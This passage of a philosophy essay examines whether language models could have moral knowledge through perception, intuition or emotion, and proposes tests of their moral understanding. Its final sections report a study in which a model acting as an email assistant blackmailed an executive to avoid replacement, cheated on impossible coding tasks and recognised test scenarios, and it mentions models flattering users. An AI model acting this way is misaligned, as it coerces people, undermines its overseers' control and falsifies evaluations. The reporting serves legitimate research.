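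Some philosophers deny that such conversions happen and hold that the person is applying a moral belief she always had to new observations. Hutton calls this ad hoc, but it is not absurd in Tolstoy's case. He may always have believed that killing a helpless man is terrible but let his theory outweigh that belief, and the sound of the head in the box could then have restored its weight. One passage of autobiography is not enough to decide between these readings. On either reading, attention had to draw on something moral, whether an emotion or an older belief, and that is enough for Hutton's main point.

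A conversion in a machine would be hard to recognise. A network does not change permanently in response to a case once its developers stop training it. A language model can still abandon a principle during a conversation when a user describes an example vividly enough, but a tester would have to find out whether the example changed the model's answer or the user's evident wish for a different one did.

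### Grasping a particular person

The accounts discussed so far all treat moral perception as the detection of moral features. Ratajczyk (2023), in *Moral Perception as Imaginative Apprehension*, thinks this leaves out most of it. He draws on the novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch, who held that what we morally perceive is particular people and situations, and that perceiving them well takes effort.

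Murdoch's example is a mother-in-law, M, who thinks her son has married beneath him. She finds his wife, D, good-hearted but unpolished, brusque and tiresomely juvenile. M behaves perfectly throughout and never lets her opinion show. Murdoch adds that D may have since emigrated or died, so any change must take place in M. M suspects that she herself is snobbish and jealous, and decides to look again. She gradually comes to see D as refreshingly simple, spontaneous and delightfully youthful.

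Murdoch took the idea of attention from Simone Weil, who described a soul emptying itself in order to receive another being as it is. The main obstacle is what Murdoch calls "the fat relentless ego", which makes us see other people in terms of ourselves. Her remedy is a just and loving gaze. Ratajczyk stresses the role of imagination in this effort. He also reports Christopher Cordner's observation that M does not discover any new details about D. Instead, D's reality now does more to shape how M sees her.

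This is a good description of something people do, but it doesn't explain what makes M's second view of D more accurate than her first. D's behaviour is the same in both cases, and Murdoch simply tells us that M is now attending properly. A different mother-in-law might talk herself into finding a spiteful girl delightful because she wants a peaceful family. Ratajczyk accepts that some imaginative apprehensions are deluded or morally harmful, but argues that this does not make them less central to moral perception. We still need a way to tell the good ones from the bad, and knowing that a gaze is loving does not give us one.

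Murdoch's view can also support an argument against letting AI systems decide legal cases, such as criminal sentencing or custody disputes, though Ratajczyk does not extend it to courts or machines. To decide justly about a person, a judge must grasp that person as an individual. This takes attention: she has to correct her own prejudices and let the reality of the person shape what she sees. An AI system reaches its decision from patterns in earlier cases, so even when its ruling is right, nobody has given the person the attention that justice required.

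Supporters of AI adjudication might answer that the system has no ego to overcome and, unlike M, is not jealous or disappointed by a son's marriage. But it learned from text by people like M on her first day, and it may have picked up their clichés about accents and clothes. Supporters might also suggest giving it more information about the defendant. If Cordner is right, that would not address the problem, because M did not need more information.

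It would not be enough for the system to look again, either. A language model asked for a kinder account of D will readily change "vulgar" to "refreshingly simple". M's new description is better than that only if it depends on what D is like, so that if D had been spiteful, M would have seen the spite when she looked again honestly. This is the sensitivity condition again, and a tester could apply it by describing two daughters-in-law with the same accent and clothes, one kind and one spiteful, and asking the system to reconsider each.

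A system that passed would weaken the argument considerably, at least as an argument about accuracy. A Murdochian could still argue that courts owe defendants the attention of someone capable of giving it. That is a claim about how courts should treat people, and it applies equally to a human judge who hurries through cases without really looking at anyone.

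## Knowing by intuition

Perception does not easily explain how people judge cases they have only read about, or general claims such as "it is wrong to destroy other people's property". According to *ethical intuitionism*, people know some moral truths non-inferentially (without basing them on other beliefs). Since language models work mainly with written cases and general claims, intuition may suit them better than perception.

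However, people use the word "intuition" for very different things. The philosopher Matt Bedke, in *Intuitionism in Ethics*, a new entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, discusses five:

- *Grasp of a self-evident proposition*: a person understands a claim, and this is enough to justify her in believing it.
- *Intellectual seeming*: a claim appears true to her when she thinks about it, whether or not she believes it.
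- *Rational apprehension*: she grasps a moral fact with her intellect, somewhat as she might see a physical one.
- *Conceptual competence*: she applies a concept such as "wrong" to a case because she has mastered the concept.
- *Fast automatic processing*: an answer comes to her quickly and without effort.

Bedke does not ask which of these a machine could have. A computer can clearly answer quickly, but it might still understand nothing, and nothing might appear true to it.

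### Self-evidence

W. D. Ross, the British philosopher who has most influenced today's intuitionists, thought that a few duties were self-evident, including keeping promises, showing gratitude and not harming people. He compared them to the axioms of mathematics, but he did not think it was self-evident what a person should do when duties conflict.

A self-evident truth need not be obvious. Audi thinks it is self-evident that a grandmother can give birth to her own grandchild, but most people have to think for a moment before they see how (she might carry a child for her daughter). Some obvious truths are not self-evident either. Everyone knows that a heavy object falls when you drop it, but they know it from experience, not from understanding the sentence. McGrath's moral example is that it is obviously wrong to encourage children to smoke. A person could fully understand that claim and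 have no justification for believing it, perhaps because she has never heard that smoking is harmful.

On Audi's definition, a proposition is self-evident if it is true and an adequate understanding of it is enough

- to justify a person in believing it, and
- to give her knowledge of it, provided that she believes it on the basis of that understanding.

The proviso matters because a student may understand why promises bind people but believe it only because her teacher said so. Any knowledge she has then comes from the teacher. Similarly, even if a language model adequately understood promises, it might output "a promise gives you a reason to act" only because raters had rewarded such answers.

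Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe as a *redescription fallacy* the inference, which some people make, that a language model can't understand moral claims because it only predicts the next word. This inference treats the objective that shaped a system as a complete description of what the system does, and it leaves out the further training that comes after text prediction. But they also warn against inferring competence from good performance, since an imitator may perform well too.

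Researchers have faced the same difficulty with grammar. They give a model the words "The keys to the cabinet" and compare the probabilities it assigns to "are" and "is". A model that only matched the verb to the nearest noun would give "is" the higher probability. Millière and Buckner also describe experiments in which researchers erased information about singular and plural from a model's internal states. The model then got worse at matching verbs to subjects, which is strong evidence that it had been using that information.

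Someone could test whether a model understands promises by using two sentences, "I expect I'll be there on Friday" and "I give you my word I'll be there on Friday." They differ by only a few words, but only the second is a promise. If the speaker then stays at home, a model that understands promising should judge her more harshly if she gave her word than if she only said she expected to come, unless her friend had released her from the promise. The tester could then erase whatever in the model carries the information that she gave her word, and see whether the model still judges her more harshly.

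As with the tyres, a case that few people have written about would make a better test. The tester could invent a custom and describe it without using the word "promise". Suppose that on some island, people hand a neighbour a blue stone to let him count on their help at the next harvest. The tester could then ask whether an islander who has handed over a stone has a reason to turn up. Anyone who understands promising will see that he does, and that the reason lapses if the neighbour gives the stone back.

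### Apprehension and conceptual competence

A model that passed such tests would give us good evidence that it understands promises. It is less clear why understanding a moral claim should justify anyone, human or machine, in believing it. Understanding "a vixen is female" justifies believing it because being female is part of what "vixen" means. Philosophers call such truths *analytic*. Ross's claims about duty do not seem analytic, and Bedke asks what about these claims, or about our powers of understanding, would let us know them without evidence from experience.

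One answer is that understanding makes us directly aware of the moral facts themselves. In the eighteenth century, Richard Price held that we use the understanding, not the senses, to see that some actions are right. Bengson, Cuneo and Shafer-Landau have recently revived his view. They argue that we can reflect on what it is to protect one's children from lethal danger and see that there must be a strong moral reason to do it. Audi now also describes adequate understanding as a direct apprehension of the concepts and relations that make a proposition true.

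Apprehension is *factive*, which means that nobody can apprehend something false. If cruelty is not good, nobody can apprehend that it is, even if it clearly seems good to them. They may be unable to tell from the inside whether they have apprehended something or only seem to have. So before we could say that a machine had apprehended that an action was wrong, we would have to know that the action was wrong and that the machine was not right merely by luck. We would also need some idea of how apprehension works, and its defenders say much more about what it achieves than about how anyone achieves it. Their account therefore gives us no good reason to deny that a machine could apprehend moral facts, but it also gives us no way to find out whether one does.

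The other answer appeals to concepts. People who have mastered a concept have criteria for applying it, though they often cannot state them. Mastering the concept of a moral reason may commit someone to certain moral claims. Audi's example is that if burning a person with a red-hot poker would cause him excruciating pain, that is a moral reason not to do it. He thinks the concept of a moral reason in some sense contains the avoidance of pain, even though the claim about the poker is not analytic. Robert Cowan has suggested that Ross's duties could be implicit commitments of this kind, which reflection makes explicit.

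This version of intuitionism is the most favourable to language models, which learn from an enormous record of how people use words like "wrong", "cruel" and "fair". If mastering those words were enough to acquire moral principles, a system that learned to use them well enough would acquire the principles too, whether or not it had any experiences.

Bedke's main objection is that this view counts too many people as conceptually confused. Someone could surely reject a moral intuition that you still find convincing after careful scrutiny, even though she has the relevant concepts, has reflected properly and makes no other error in her thinking. She might be mistaken, but her mistake would not be like denying that vixens are female. For example, G. E. Moore thought that right actions are right because they produce the most good, whereas Ross thought that a promise matters in its own right. If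 Ross's view were part of the concept of duty, Moore would not have fully grasped the concept, even though he wrote one of the most influential books in moral philosophy.

The objection seems right, at least for principles that thoughtful people dispute. So a model's command of moral language may show that it understands what people are arguing about, but not that its own position is correct. By the same reasoning, a model that rejects a principle most of us accept may still understand it.

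### Seemings

Most recent intuitionists avoid relying on self-evidence. Many rely instead on seemings, and their central principle is Michael Huemer's *phenomenal conservatism*. He states it in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Conservatism*, in nearly these words:

If it seems to a person that P, then, unless she has defeaters, she thereby has at least some justification for believing P.

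*Defeaters* are grounds for doubt. If a stick in water looks bent but feels straight, its feel is evidence that it is not bent. If a wall looks red and you learn that a red light is shining on it, you can no longer trust how it looks, though you have no evidence that it is another colour. Huemer applies the same principle to ethics. When we think about pushing a man in front of a moving train, it seems wrong, and without defeaters this is reason enough to think that it is.

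He also argues that denying the principle is self-defeating. Every belief with any claim to be justified ultimately rests on how things seem. If seemings could not justify beliefs, nobody would be justified in believing anything, including that seemings cannot justify beliefs. But as Laurence BonJour replied, the argument shows at most that *some* seemings justify beliefs. Moral seemings might not be among them.

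Whether the principle applies to a machine depends on what a seeming is. Most phenomenal conservatives conclude that it is a kind of experience that represents something as being so. It isn't a belief, because a stick in water still looks bent to people who know it is straight. Huemer thinks it isn't a disposition to believe either. A mother may be disposed to believe her son is innocent because she can't bear the alternative, even though he doesn't seem innocent to her. If seemings are experiences, a system without experiences has no seemings, and phenomenal conservatism gives it no justification for anything.

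Nobody knows whether any current system has experiences, and asking one doesn't help much. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) argues that language can represent experience in detail without settling whether any experience exists. A model can learn the phrase "it just seems wrong to me" from people to whom things do seem wrong. *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?* (2023) notes that users could easily get the models of that time to claim consciousness and then to deny it.

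A model's denial that it is conscious is no more informative than a claim that it is. In an example from *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Small Large Language Models* (2026), researchers asked Qwen3-32b, a model from Alibaba Cloud, whether it experiences or merely computes. Its written reasoning cited the company that made it and general claims about what machines can do, which it could have taken from articles on the subject. A white paper quoted in Daily Nous' *AI Development and Consciousness* (2025) calls scientific agreement on a set of tests for machine consciousness "an ambitious goal".

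### What a high probability on "wrong" amounts to

A language model has something that looks a little like a seeming. Suppose it is given a description of the tyre-slashing that ends "What he did was", and assigns a probability of 0.9 to "wrong" as the next word. Like a seeming, this probability comes in degrees and precedes the answer.

But the probability of "wrong" is the probability of a word in a context, not of a proposition. If the user asks for an answer in French, it will fall almost to zero, though the model's assessment of the act has not changed. It may also fall if the user asks for a speech by a character who admires vandals. A seeming that the act is wrong would not depend on the language of the reply or the character speaking.

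The probability is perhaps closer to a disposition to assert that the act was wrong, since at a temperature of 1, a probability of 0.9 means that the model will produce "wrong" nine times in ten. But producing a sentence isn't always asserting it; actors, for example, don't assert their lines. And even a real disposition to assert something would not be a seeming. It can have other sources, as Huemer argues about dispositions to believe. The mother's disposition comes from hope, and a model's may come from the user's evident wish for a certain answer, a developer's policy, or how often "wrong" follows such descriptions.

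By itself, then, the number measures only a disposition to produce a word. Something more like a seeming might lie behind that disposition. To show this, researchers would have to find an internal state that represents the act as wrong in any language or wording and normally makes the model more likely to condemn it. The state should also persist when the model writes the speech by the vandal's admirer, much as a stick in water still looks bent to someone who knows it is straight. Such a state would play the role that seemings play in human thinking. We still wouldn't know whether anything appeared to the model, which would be the important question for most phenomenal conservatives.

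Their answer reflects a wider view about justification called *internalism*, according to which whether a belief is justified depends entirely on the believer's own mental states. Internalists think that even if an evil demon were deceiving us about everything, we would still be justified in believing what seems true to us, because our mental states would be the same. On this view, if a machine has no mental states, nothing could justify its verdict.

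Even if a machine had seemings, they might not justify its beliefs when they conflicted. *The problem of mutual defeat in Strong Phenomenal Conservatism* raises the difficulty that conflicting appearances defeat each other. The paper's main examples are optical illusions, but the difficulty would also affect a model to which an act seemed wrong in one wording and permissible in another. Neither seeming would justify a belief about the act unless the model had a reason to trust one wording more. The reversals that Libert and colleagues found suggest that a model with seemings could face such conflicts.

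### Quick beliefs instead of seemings

People may not have special moral seemings either. Elijah Chudnoff and John Bengson defend *quasi-perceptualism*, the view that an intuition presents a claim as true much as vision presents an apple as red. Cecchini (2022), in *Are moral intuitions intellectual perceptions?*, argues that moral psychology can do without such states. His example is Giulio Regeni, an Italian doctoral student who was tortured and killed in Cairo in 2016. People who hear the details immediately judge that this was wrong. Quasi-perceptualists think an impression of wrongness comes first and leads to that belief, but Cecchini sees no need to posit one.

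Cecchini considers three features that any account of moral intuition should explain. Intuitions come automatically, they feel compelling, and they can persist after someone has rejected them. Emotions have all three features, so intuitions might be emotions. Fear, for example, arises without effort, holds our attention, and continues on a bungee platform even when we know the rope is safe. Intuitions might also be what Cecchini calls type 1 beliefs, which people form by fast, automatic processing. Such a belief feels compelling if the person is also confident of it, and it can conflict with what she believes on reflection.

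The comparison with visual illusions also seems weaker to him than it first appears. Illusions are much the same for nearly everyone, and the stick looks just as bent after you learn the truth. Moral intuitions vary far more with culture and upbringing, and they tend to weaken when people reflect on reasons against them. (The weakening he reports is slight, so it would not be decisive evidence on its own.)

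Defenders of quasi-perceptualism can reply that intuition has a distinctive feel. In Chudnoff's best example, a teacher proves to a schoolboy that 0.999… = 1. Let x = 0.999…, so that 10x = 9.999…; subtracting x from 10x leaves 9x = 9, and therefore x = 1. The boy accepts this but remains mystified. An older student realises that 0.999… is the sum 0.9 + 0.09 + 0.009 + …, which tends towards 1, and the claim becomes plain to him. Chudnoff thinks that the student seems to be aware of what makes the claim true, whereas the boy only appreciates an argument for it. Cecchini answers that the student reaches the conclusion more automatically and has the satisfaction of making sense of something. Moral intuitions often come without that satisfaction, as when many of Jonathan Haidt's subjects condemned secret, harmless sex between adult siblings but could not say why.

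Cecchini sets aside questions of justification and is not sceptical about moral intuitions, but his view poses a problem for phenomenal conservatism. Huemer's principle avoids circularity because the seeming that supports a belief is not itself a belief. If moral intuitions are beliefs, they would have to support themselves. Richard Foley showed what is wrong with self-support using the example of someone who forms a belief with not quite enough evidence to justify it. If merely having a belief helped to justify it, hers would become justified as soon as she formed it.

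Fast processing is also too broad a category to explain moral knowledge. As Bedke points out, it probably produces hunches and impulses as well as intuitions. Language models have a rough counterpart to fast and slow thinking, since they can answer immediately or write out some reasoning first. But an immediate answer could be an insight, a guess or a cliché. To tell which, we have to ask about the reliability of the process that produced it.

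### Reliability without experience

Reliabilists hold that a belief based on an intuition is justified only if a reliable process produced it. An example from Peter Markie shows the appeal of this view. A man looks at a walnut tree, and because of a malfunction in his brain it seems to him that someone planted it on 24 April 1914. Phenomenal conservatives must grant that, if he has no reason for doubt, he has some justification for believing this. Huemer accepts the result, though he adds that any normal person would know that nobody can date a tree by looking at it. A reliabilist can simply say that the man's belief is unjustified.

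If justification depends on reliability, it may not require experience. A process that usually gave true moral verdicts would be equally reliable with or without experience. A reliabilist could still insist that a machine must have beliefs before any of them can be justified, but its lack of seemings would no longer count against it.

The harder problem is measuring its reliability. We can check a thermometer against other thermometers and the freezing point of water, but we usually check a moral verdict against our own moral judgements, many of which rest on intuition. BonJour and others think people need evidence that their seemings are reliable before relying on them. Huemer replies that if every justification needed a further one, nobody could ever finish justifying anything. That is a reasonable defence of people who trust their own intuitions, since they have to start somewhere, but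 it is less persuasive as a defence of trusting a new device, because we can test the device against our own judgements.

### Lu on moral properties and human experience

Experience might also matter if moral features themselves depend on it. Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, considers future systems that could work out their own moral principles, form intentions based on them and revise them on reflection. Lu denies that current language models reason morally, partly because they produce moral judgements by predicting text. That reason alone comes close to the redescription fallacy, but Lu's main argument concerns the future systems and is explicitly conditional.

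Mackie thought that objective moral properties would be too strange to exist, because they would motivate anyone who recognised them and people would need a special faculty of intuition to detect them. Some realists reply that moral properties are ordinary natural properties, grounded in human biology, psychology or social practices. Others say that we detect them by ordinary means, such as evolved emotions or a feeling of correctness like the one that accompanies perception. Lu observes that both sides describe moral properties partly in terms of human psychology. An advanced AI system might have no conscious feelings or intuitions, so both descriptions may need revision before they apply to it.

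Lu adds that what counts as "natural" may differ between species. For humans, natural facts include hormones, beliefs and institutions. For an AI system, Lu suggests, the basic items are things like its numerical weights and the procedures that adjust them. Anyone who identifies moral properties with natural ones would then need to specify whose notion of "natural" they are using.

This last step is doubtful because it draws a conclusion about the nature of what is judged from what the judge is made of. The neighbour's ownership of his car is the same fact whether a brain or a computer considers it, and people don't need to describe ownership in terms of neurons to count it as natural. How a judge detects wrongness is also separate from what wrongness is, just as skin and mercury can both track temperature even though they respond to heat very differently.

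Lu's argument is stronger against theories on which wrongness consists in a human response, such as a tendency to provoke a certain feeling in people. A machine without that feeling could not detect wrongness as we do. It might still track wrongness, but only by accurately predicting our feelings, as a colour-blind person can identify red objects with an instrument.

### Disagreement

The most familiar objection to self-evidence is that people who understand the same moral claims still disagree about them. If understanding a self-evident principle is enough to know it, people who understand it adequately should come to accept it. Yet hardly any substantive principle that intuitionists have proposed has won universal agreement, even among philosophers who have studied it for years.

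Intuitionists have several replies to the objection that people disagree about supposedly self-evident moral truths. Samuel Clarke, writing in 1706, attributed some of the doubt to stupidity, corruption or perverseness. Price thought that people can grasp a truth faintly, and Ross thought that some truths become evident only with moral maturity. These replies show that disagreement is compatible with self-evidence. But either party to a dispute can use them against the other, so they do not help anyone decide who is right.

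A better reply is that much moral disagreement has other sources. Two people who disagree about boiling lobsters alive may disagree only about whether lobsters feel pain. People who disagree about pushing a large man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley may agree that saving five lives counts in favour and killing him counts against, and disagree only about how much weight each has. Ross never claimed that the weights were self-evident. This reply works for modest principles, such as that causing pain counts against an action. It works less well for claims that Ross and Moore disagreed about, such as whether promises have any weight of their own.

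These distinctions are useful when two language models give conflicting answers. A tester can state in the prompt that lobsters feel pain and see whether the answers still conflict. If they do, she can ask each model whether the lobster's pain counts against boiling it at all, and then whether the cook acts wrongly. This is easier to do with models than with people, who rarely have the patience for such a series of questions.

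Disagreement may also give us reason to doubt seemings. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong compares relying on intuitions that vary between people to picking one thermometer at random from a box of a hundred when you know some are unreliable. Bedke thinks this overstates the problem, because you don't always have to stop trusting your eyes when someone tells you that things look different to her. It is also hard to tell how much intuitions differ, because people in experiments report their judgements, which may no longer match what first seemed true to them.

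One person's answers can also vary with the wording of the question. In 1996 experiments that Bedke describes, Petrinovich and O'Neill gave people trolley cases in different wordings. On average, people slightly disagreed with taking an option when its description mentioned the death of one person, but slightly agreed when it mentioned saving five. Bedke replies that people can change how strongly they approve without changing their verdict, and that the results may not extend to simpler claims about what counts for or against an action. Similarly, if the probability a model gives to "wrong" falls from 0.95 to 0.85, that is much less worrying than a reversal.

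### Sidgwick's tests

Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian utilitarian who took intuition seriously, thought that people easily mistake impulses and familiar opinions for self-evident truths. He therefore proposed four tests for a proposition that appears self-evident. It should be clear and precise, still appear self-evident after careful reflection, and be consistent with the other propositions we accept as self-evident, and other people, or at least experts, should not generally deny it. Sidgwick meant the tests for human thinkers, but we can also apply them to principles that a language model produces.

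**Clarity and precision.** A model asked about property may say that it is wrong to destroy other people's belongings without good reason. This principle is less precise than it sounds, because "good reason" leaves open everything people disagree about, including whether the kidnappers' car is an exception. A tester should ask the model to say what counts as a good reason before looking at any cases, and then hold it to that answer.

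A model can produce pages of what looks like careful reflection on request. But Lu cites studies that found only a weak correlation between whether a model's intermediate text is correct and whether its final answer is correct. Lu also notes that training on human preferences often makes models flatter users and avoid disagreeing with them. To check whether a model gave up a principle because of an argument or only because the user was displeased, a tester can present the same argument in two conversations, one with a user who wants the argument to succeed and one with a user who wants it to fail. If the model is reflecting on the argument, it should reach the same answer in both.

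Machines are easier to test for consistency than people are, because a tester can put thousands of related questions to a model. Three claims that Bedke lists from Peter Singer's work would make a good start. The first is that you may decline to give $5 to save a child on the other side of the world. The second is that it is wrong to walk past a child drowning in a pond to save $5 on cleaning your shoes. The third is that physical distance is not directly relevant to morality. Many people are inclined to accept all three, so they need to find some other difference between the two cases, such as how many other people could help, or give up one of the claims. The same applies to a model that endorses all three. As with Libert and colleagues' tests, passing would not show that the model's moral views were right.

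When several leading models accept a moral principle, their agreement is little evidence that the principle is true, though it may look like agreement among experts. The models learned from much of the same writing, and developers trained them further in similar ways, so they can share the same errors. A model's agreement with the people whose text it learned from is also weak evidence, for largely the same reason. It would be stronger evidence if the model had reached the principle in a way that did not depend on those people already accepting it.

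Sidgwick's own results are a reason not to expect too much from the tests. He used the tests to reach the principles that one person's good matters as much as anyone else's, and that a rational person must aim at the good generally. He derived utilitarianism from these principles and some further claims about what is good. Ross reflected just as carefully and concluded that utilitarianism was false.

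## Knowing through emotion

Hutton thinks that attention could not have changed Tolstoy's mind about the guillotine, and that emotion did. If people learn what is wrong largely by being horrified, indignant or ashamed, a machine that feels nothing would seem unable to learn it the same way. As an argument:

1. Basic moral knowledge comes only through emotional experience.
2. Machines have no emotional experience.
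3. So machines have no basic moral knowledge.

In *Sentimental Perceptualism and the Challenge from Cognitive Bases*, Milona and Naar call a source of justification basic if it does not rely on some other state to justify the same belief. Sight is basic in this sense, but testimony isn't, since the speaker needs some other way of knowing what she tells you. Because the conclusion concerns only basic sources, it allows that a machine might have moral knowledge second-hand.

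Cowan's *Epistemic Sentimentalism and Epistemic Reason-Responsiveness* defines *epistemic sentimentalism* as the view that emotions are *a* source of immediate justification for evaluative beliefs, as long as the person has no defeaters. It leaves open whether there are others. The argument needs emotion to be the only source, because a machine might use another if there were one. Milona and Naar discuss a stronger view, *sentimental perceptualism*, on which emotional experiences are the basic source of all substantive moral justification. "Substantive" excludes conceptual truths, perhaps including the principle that two acts can't differ morally unless they differ in their base facts. So even on the stronger view, an unfeeling machine might know that two identical tyre-slashings must have the same moral status, though it couldn't know at first hand that either was wrong.

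### Indignation as evidence

The philosopher Sabine Döring gives the example of watching a caretaker punish a toddler harshly. You feel indignant, and through that feeling the punishment seems unjust to you, much as it seems to you that a cat is on the mat when you see one there. Sentimentalists think this seeming can justify believing that the punishment is unjust, even if you hold no principle about punishing toddlers.

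Philosophers who think emotions can give us moral knowledge disagree about what an emotion is. Christine Tappolet thinks emotions are perceptions of value that require no moral concepts, which would explain how animals can be afraid or angry. Antti Kauppinen holds that moral intuitions are themselves emotions, and that the way an emotion feels is crucial to what it represents. Sabine Roeser also thinks moral intuitions are typically emotions, but she holds that an emotion is a judgement too, with feeling and thought as two aspects of one state. Kauppinen's view is the least favourable to machines, because if the way indignation feels helps to determine its content, an unfelt state cannot present a punishment as unjust in the way that indignation does.

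Sentimentalism appeals partly because it answers Mackie's complaint about a special faculty of intuition. It relies instead on emotions such as guilt and indignation, which everybody already believes exist. Cowan adds that it fits how people talk. For example, someone may say that she realised what she had done to her partner only when she felt remorse.

### Emotions need something to respond to

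Julien Deonna and Fabrice Teroni think that emotions are a poor analogue of perception because an emotion depends on a prior mental state, which they call its *cognitive base*. You cannot fear a dog unless you already see it, hear it, remember it or believe that it is there, whereas you can see a tomato's redness without first having any other access to it.

Milona and Naar separate several problems here. First, my belief that a bear is charging causes my fear, and the danger itself may play no part, so it is unclear how the fear puts me in touch with danger. Second, people feel emotions about things that nobody could perceive, and it is hard to see how such emotions could give anything like perceptual access to those things. Third, the mental state an emotion is based on seems to justify the emotion as well as cause it. If I have no good reason to believe that I lied to my partner, my guilt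 about the lie seems unjustified too, and guilt starts to look more like a judgement than an experience.

Robert Roberts replies that some perceptions also depend on other states. A person can stare for minutes at a rabbit that matches its surroundings and see it only when somebody tells her it is there. Milona and Naar advise sentimentalists not to rely on this reply, because someone who has learned to recognise rabbits can do so without help from any current belief, whereas fear needs its base every time. They suggest admitting the difference and answering the problems individually. They think this is possible, but only if sentimentalists accept further claims that are highly controversial. Graham Oddie goes as far as to hold that values themselves cause the desires that represent them.

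On the third problem, Cowan grants that emotions can be justified or unjustified depending on the evidence, but denies that this stops them from generating justification. This seems right. My guilt might be based on the belief that I lied, which doesn't by itself include the judgment that I did wrong. If the guilt justifies me in believing that I did wrong, it has added something the belief lacked, even if it could not have done so without a good basis.

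Neither paper considers language models, but emotion's dependence on a base is not obviously a handicap for them. Defenders of moral perception struggled to explain how people judge cases they have only read about. Sentimentalists can say that people feel indignation at a written report as readily as at something they see. So if a model had emotions, being unable to see would not stop it from learning from them.

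### Emotions that misfire

People sometimes feel indignant because they are tired, contemptuous because of how somebody speaks, or guilty about things that were not their fault. If a belief must come from a reliable source to count as knowledge, emotions seem to be a poor source of moral knowledge.

Hutton answered this objection in 2025. He accepts that emotions are often wrong, but argues that what must be reliable is the person's habit of basing moral beliefs on them. A person often has defeaters for an emotion, such as the knowledge that she is hungry or envious, and she can learn not to trust it when she does. Suppose that 60 of her 100 most recent bouts of indignation were fitting and 40 were not. If her warning signs lead her to disregard 35 of the bad ones and 10 of the good ones, she relies on 55, of which 50 are right. Her emotions are right 60% of the time and her habit is right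 about 91% of the time. (These numbers are only an illustration.)

The habit helps only if people have signs that an emotion is misleading them. A woman who has found that her angry judgements often look silly the next morning can learn that anger misleads her. But a man whose whole town despises foreigners may never come to distrust his contempt, since his calmer feelings and his neighbours' all agree with it. Hutton's answer explains how emotions could yield knowledge despite being unreliable, but not how often they do.

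It also weakens the case against machines. Cowan distinguishes two forms of sentimentalism. Reliabilists require an experience produced by a reliable process, while phenomenalists appeal to how the emotion feels, as if it were telling you that the belief is true. Hutton's kind of defence, which rests on a good success rate, suits the reliabilist. But, as with intuition, a process can be just as reliable without experience, so the reliabilist must explain why the emotion has to be felt. The phenomenalist can explain this, but must accept that a fit of envy gives an envious person some justification whenever she has no grounds to doubt it. It is therefore hard to state the first premise in a way that both accounts for misfiring emotions and excludes machines.

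### Knowing that it is wrong and grasping that it is

A sentimentalist might fall back on the claim that emotion is necessary for moral understanding, wherever moral knowledge comes from. *The Role of Affect in Moral Grasp and Understanding* defends this claim and borrows an example from the philosopher Alison Hills. Eleanor believes that eating meat is wrong because her trustworthy friend Mary told her so. Mary understands why it is wrong, while Eleanor may only know that it is.

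Hills explains the difference by Mary's abilities. Mary can explain in her own words why eating meat is wrong, follow someone else's explanation, and reach the right conclusion about a similar case, such as animal testing. *The Role of Affect* objects that Mary has all these abilities even while she is asleep, when she isn't actively grasping anything. When she is awake and reflecting that eating meat is wrong, she does grasp it, but she needn't be explaining or inferring anything. On the paper's account, the abilities are signs of understanding, and the understanding itself is a feeling. The paper compares this with learning that the sun has 1.3 million times the volume of the earth. You can know the figure and still not take it in until someone holds an apple seed next to a football. In the same way, Mary's dismay at conditions on factory farms makes her take in that eating meat is wrong.

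Seeing the seed and the ball adds something, but someone who can use the ratio to work out how many earths would fit into half the sun understands it better than someone who only gasped. Similarly, a farm inspector who has seen so many bad sheds that she no longer feels anything may still explain what is wrong with the next one better than a horrified visitor could. It would be odd to say that the visitor grasps the wrong and she doesn't. Emotion often leads people to understand a wrong and keeps it in their minds, but understanding doesn't consist in emotion. A language model that passed tests of the abilities Hills describes, using unfamiliar cases, would therefore have a good claim to some moral understanding.

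### Three ways to have an emotion

The second premise is that machines have no emotional experience. Cowan lists five elements that philosophers generally find in a typical emotion. Guilt about a lie, for example, includes a belief that I lied, an evaluation of the lie as wrong, a motive to apologise, an unpleasant feeling, and bodily changes such as a dry mouth. A machine could have some of these without the others, so people may mean three different things when they say that a system has an emotion.

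A machine may *represent* an emotion, as a novelist represents a character's jealousy without being jealous. It may have a state with the emotion's *functional role*, meaning its usual causes and effects, such as a state that arises after the machine breaks a promise and makes it more likely to apologise. Or it may *feel* the emotion, which is the only one of the three that is emotional experience.

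In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for the first two in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic, where they work. They chose 171 emotion words, such as "calm" and "desperate". For each word, they had the model write short stories about a character who feels that emotion, 12 on each of 100 topics. They then recorded the model's internal activity, a long list of numbers at each point in the text. To get a direction that stands for desperation, they averaged the activity over all the stories about desperation and subtracted the average across all the emotions. They call this direction an *emotion vector*. They also removed patterns that appear in emotionally neutral text.

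Researchers can measure how active each emotion vector is when the model reads something new. In one test, a cheerful user reports taking Tylenol, a painkiller, and asks for help getting more. The "terrified" vector was more active when the dose was 8,000 milligrams than when it was 1,000, though the user still sounded delighted. Something in the model was responding to the danger rather than the mood of the words, as sentimentalists say fear does. The "angry" vector became active when a user asked for features to keep young, poorer players spending money in a game of chance, and the model reasoned about who would be harmed.

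Measurements like these can mislead. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated part of the method using only a fixed list of numbers for each word, based on the words that usually appear near it. Such a list gives "sharp" the same numbers in "a sharp pain" as in "a sharp suit". The original stories were not public, so Barenholtz used 709 that a smaller model had written from the same instructions, which forbade naming the emotion. The lists still distinguished twelve emotions quite well, ranking a story about the emotion in question above a story about another about 84 to 88% of the time. Finding an emotion in a model's activity may therefore show only that stories about the same emotion share a vocabulary.

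But Sofroniew and colleagues also *steered* the model, adding an emotion vector to its activity while it worked. Barenholtz does not dispute experiments of this kind. In one, the model played an email assistant that learns that a new system will soon replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. Without steering, it blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. A small push towards "desperate" raised this to 72%, and an equal push towards "calm" lowered it to 0%. (They used an earlier version of the model because the final one too often recognised the scenario as a test.) In a set of programming tasks that no honest solution could pass, the model cheated about 5% of the time with a strong push away from "desperate" and about 70% of the time with a strong push towards it, sometimes with no sign of desperation in what it wrote.

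They also asked the model to choose between pairs of activities drawn from a set of 64, and ranked the activities by its choices. Being trusted with something important ranked far above helping someone defraud elderly people. Steering the model towards "blissful" while it read about an activity raised that activity in the ranking, and steering it towards "hostile" lowered it.

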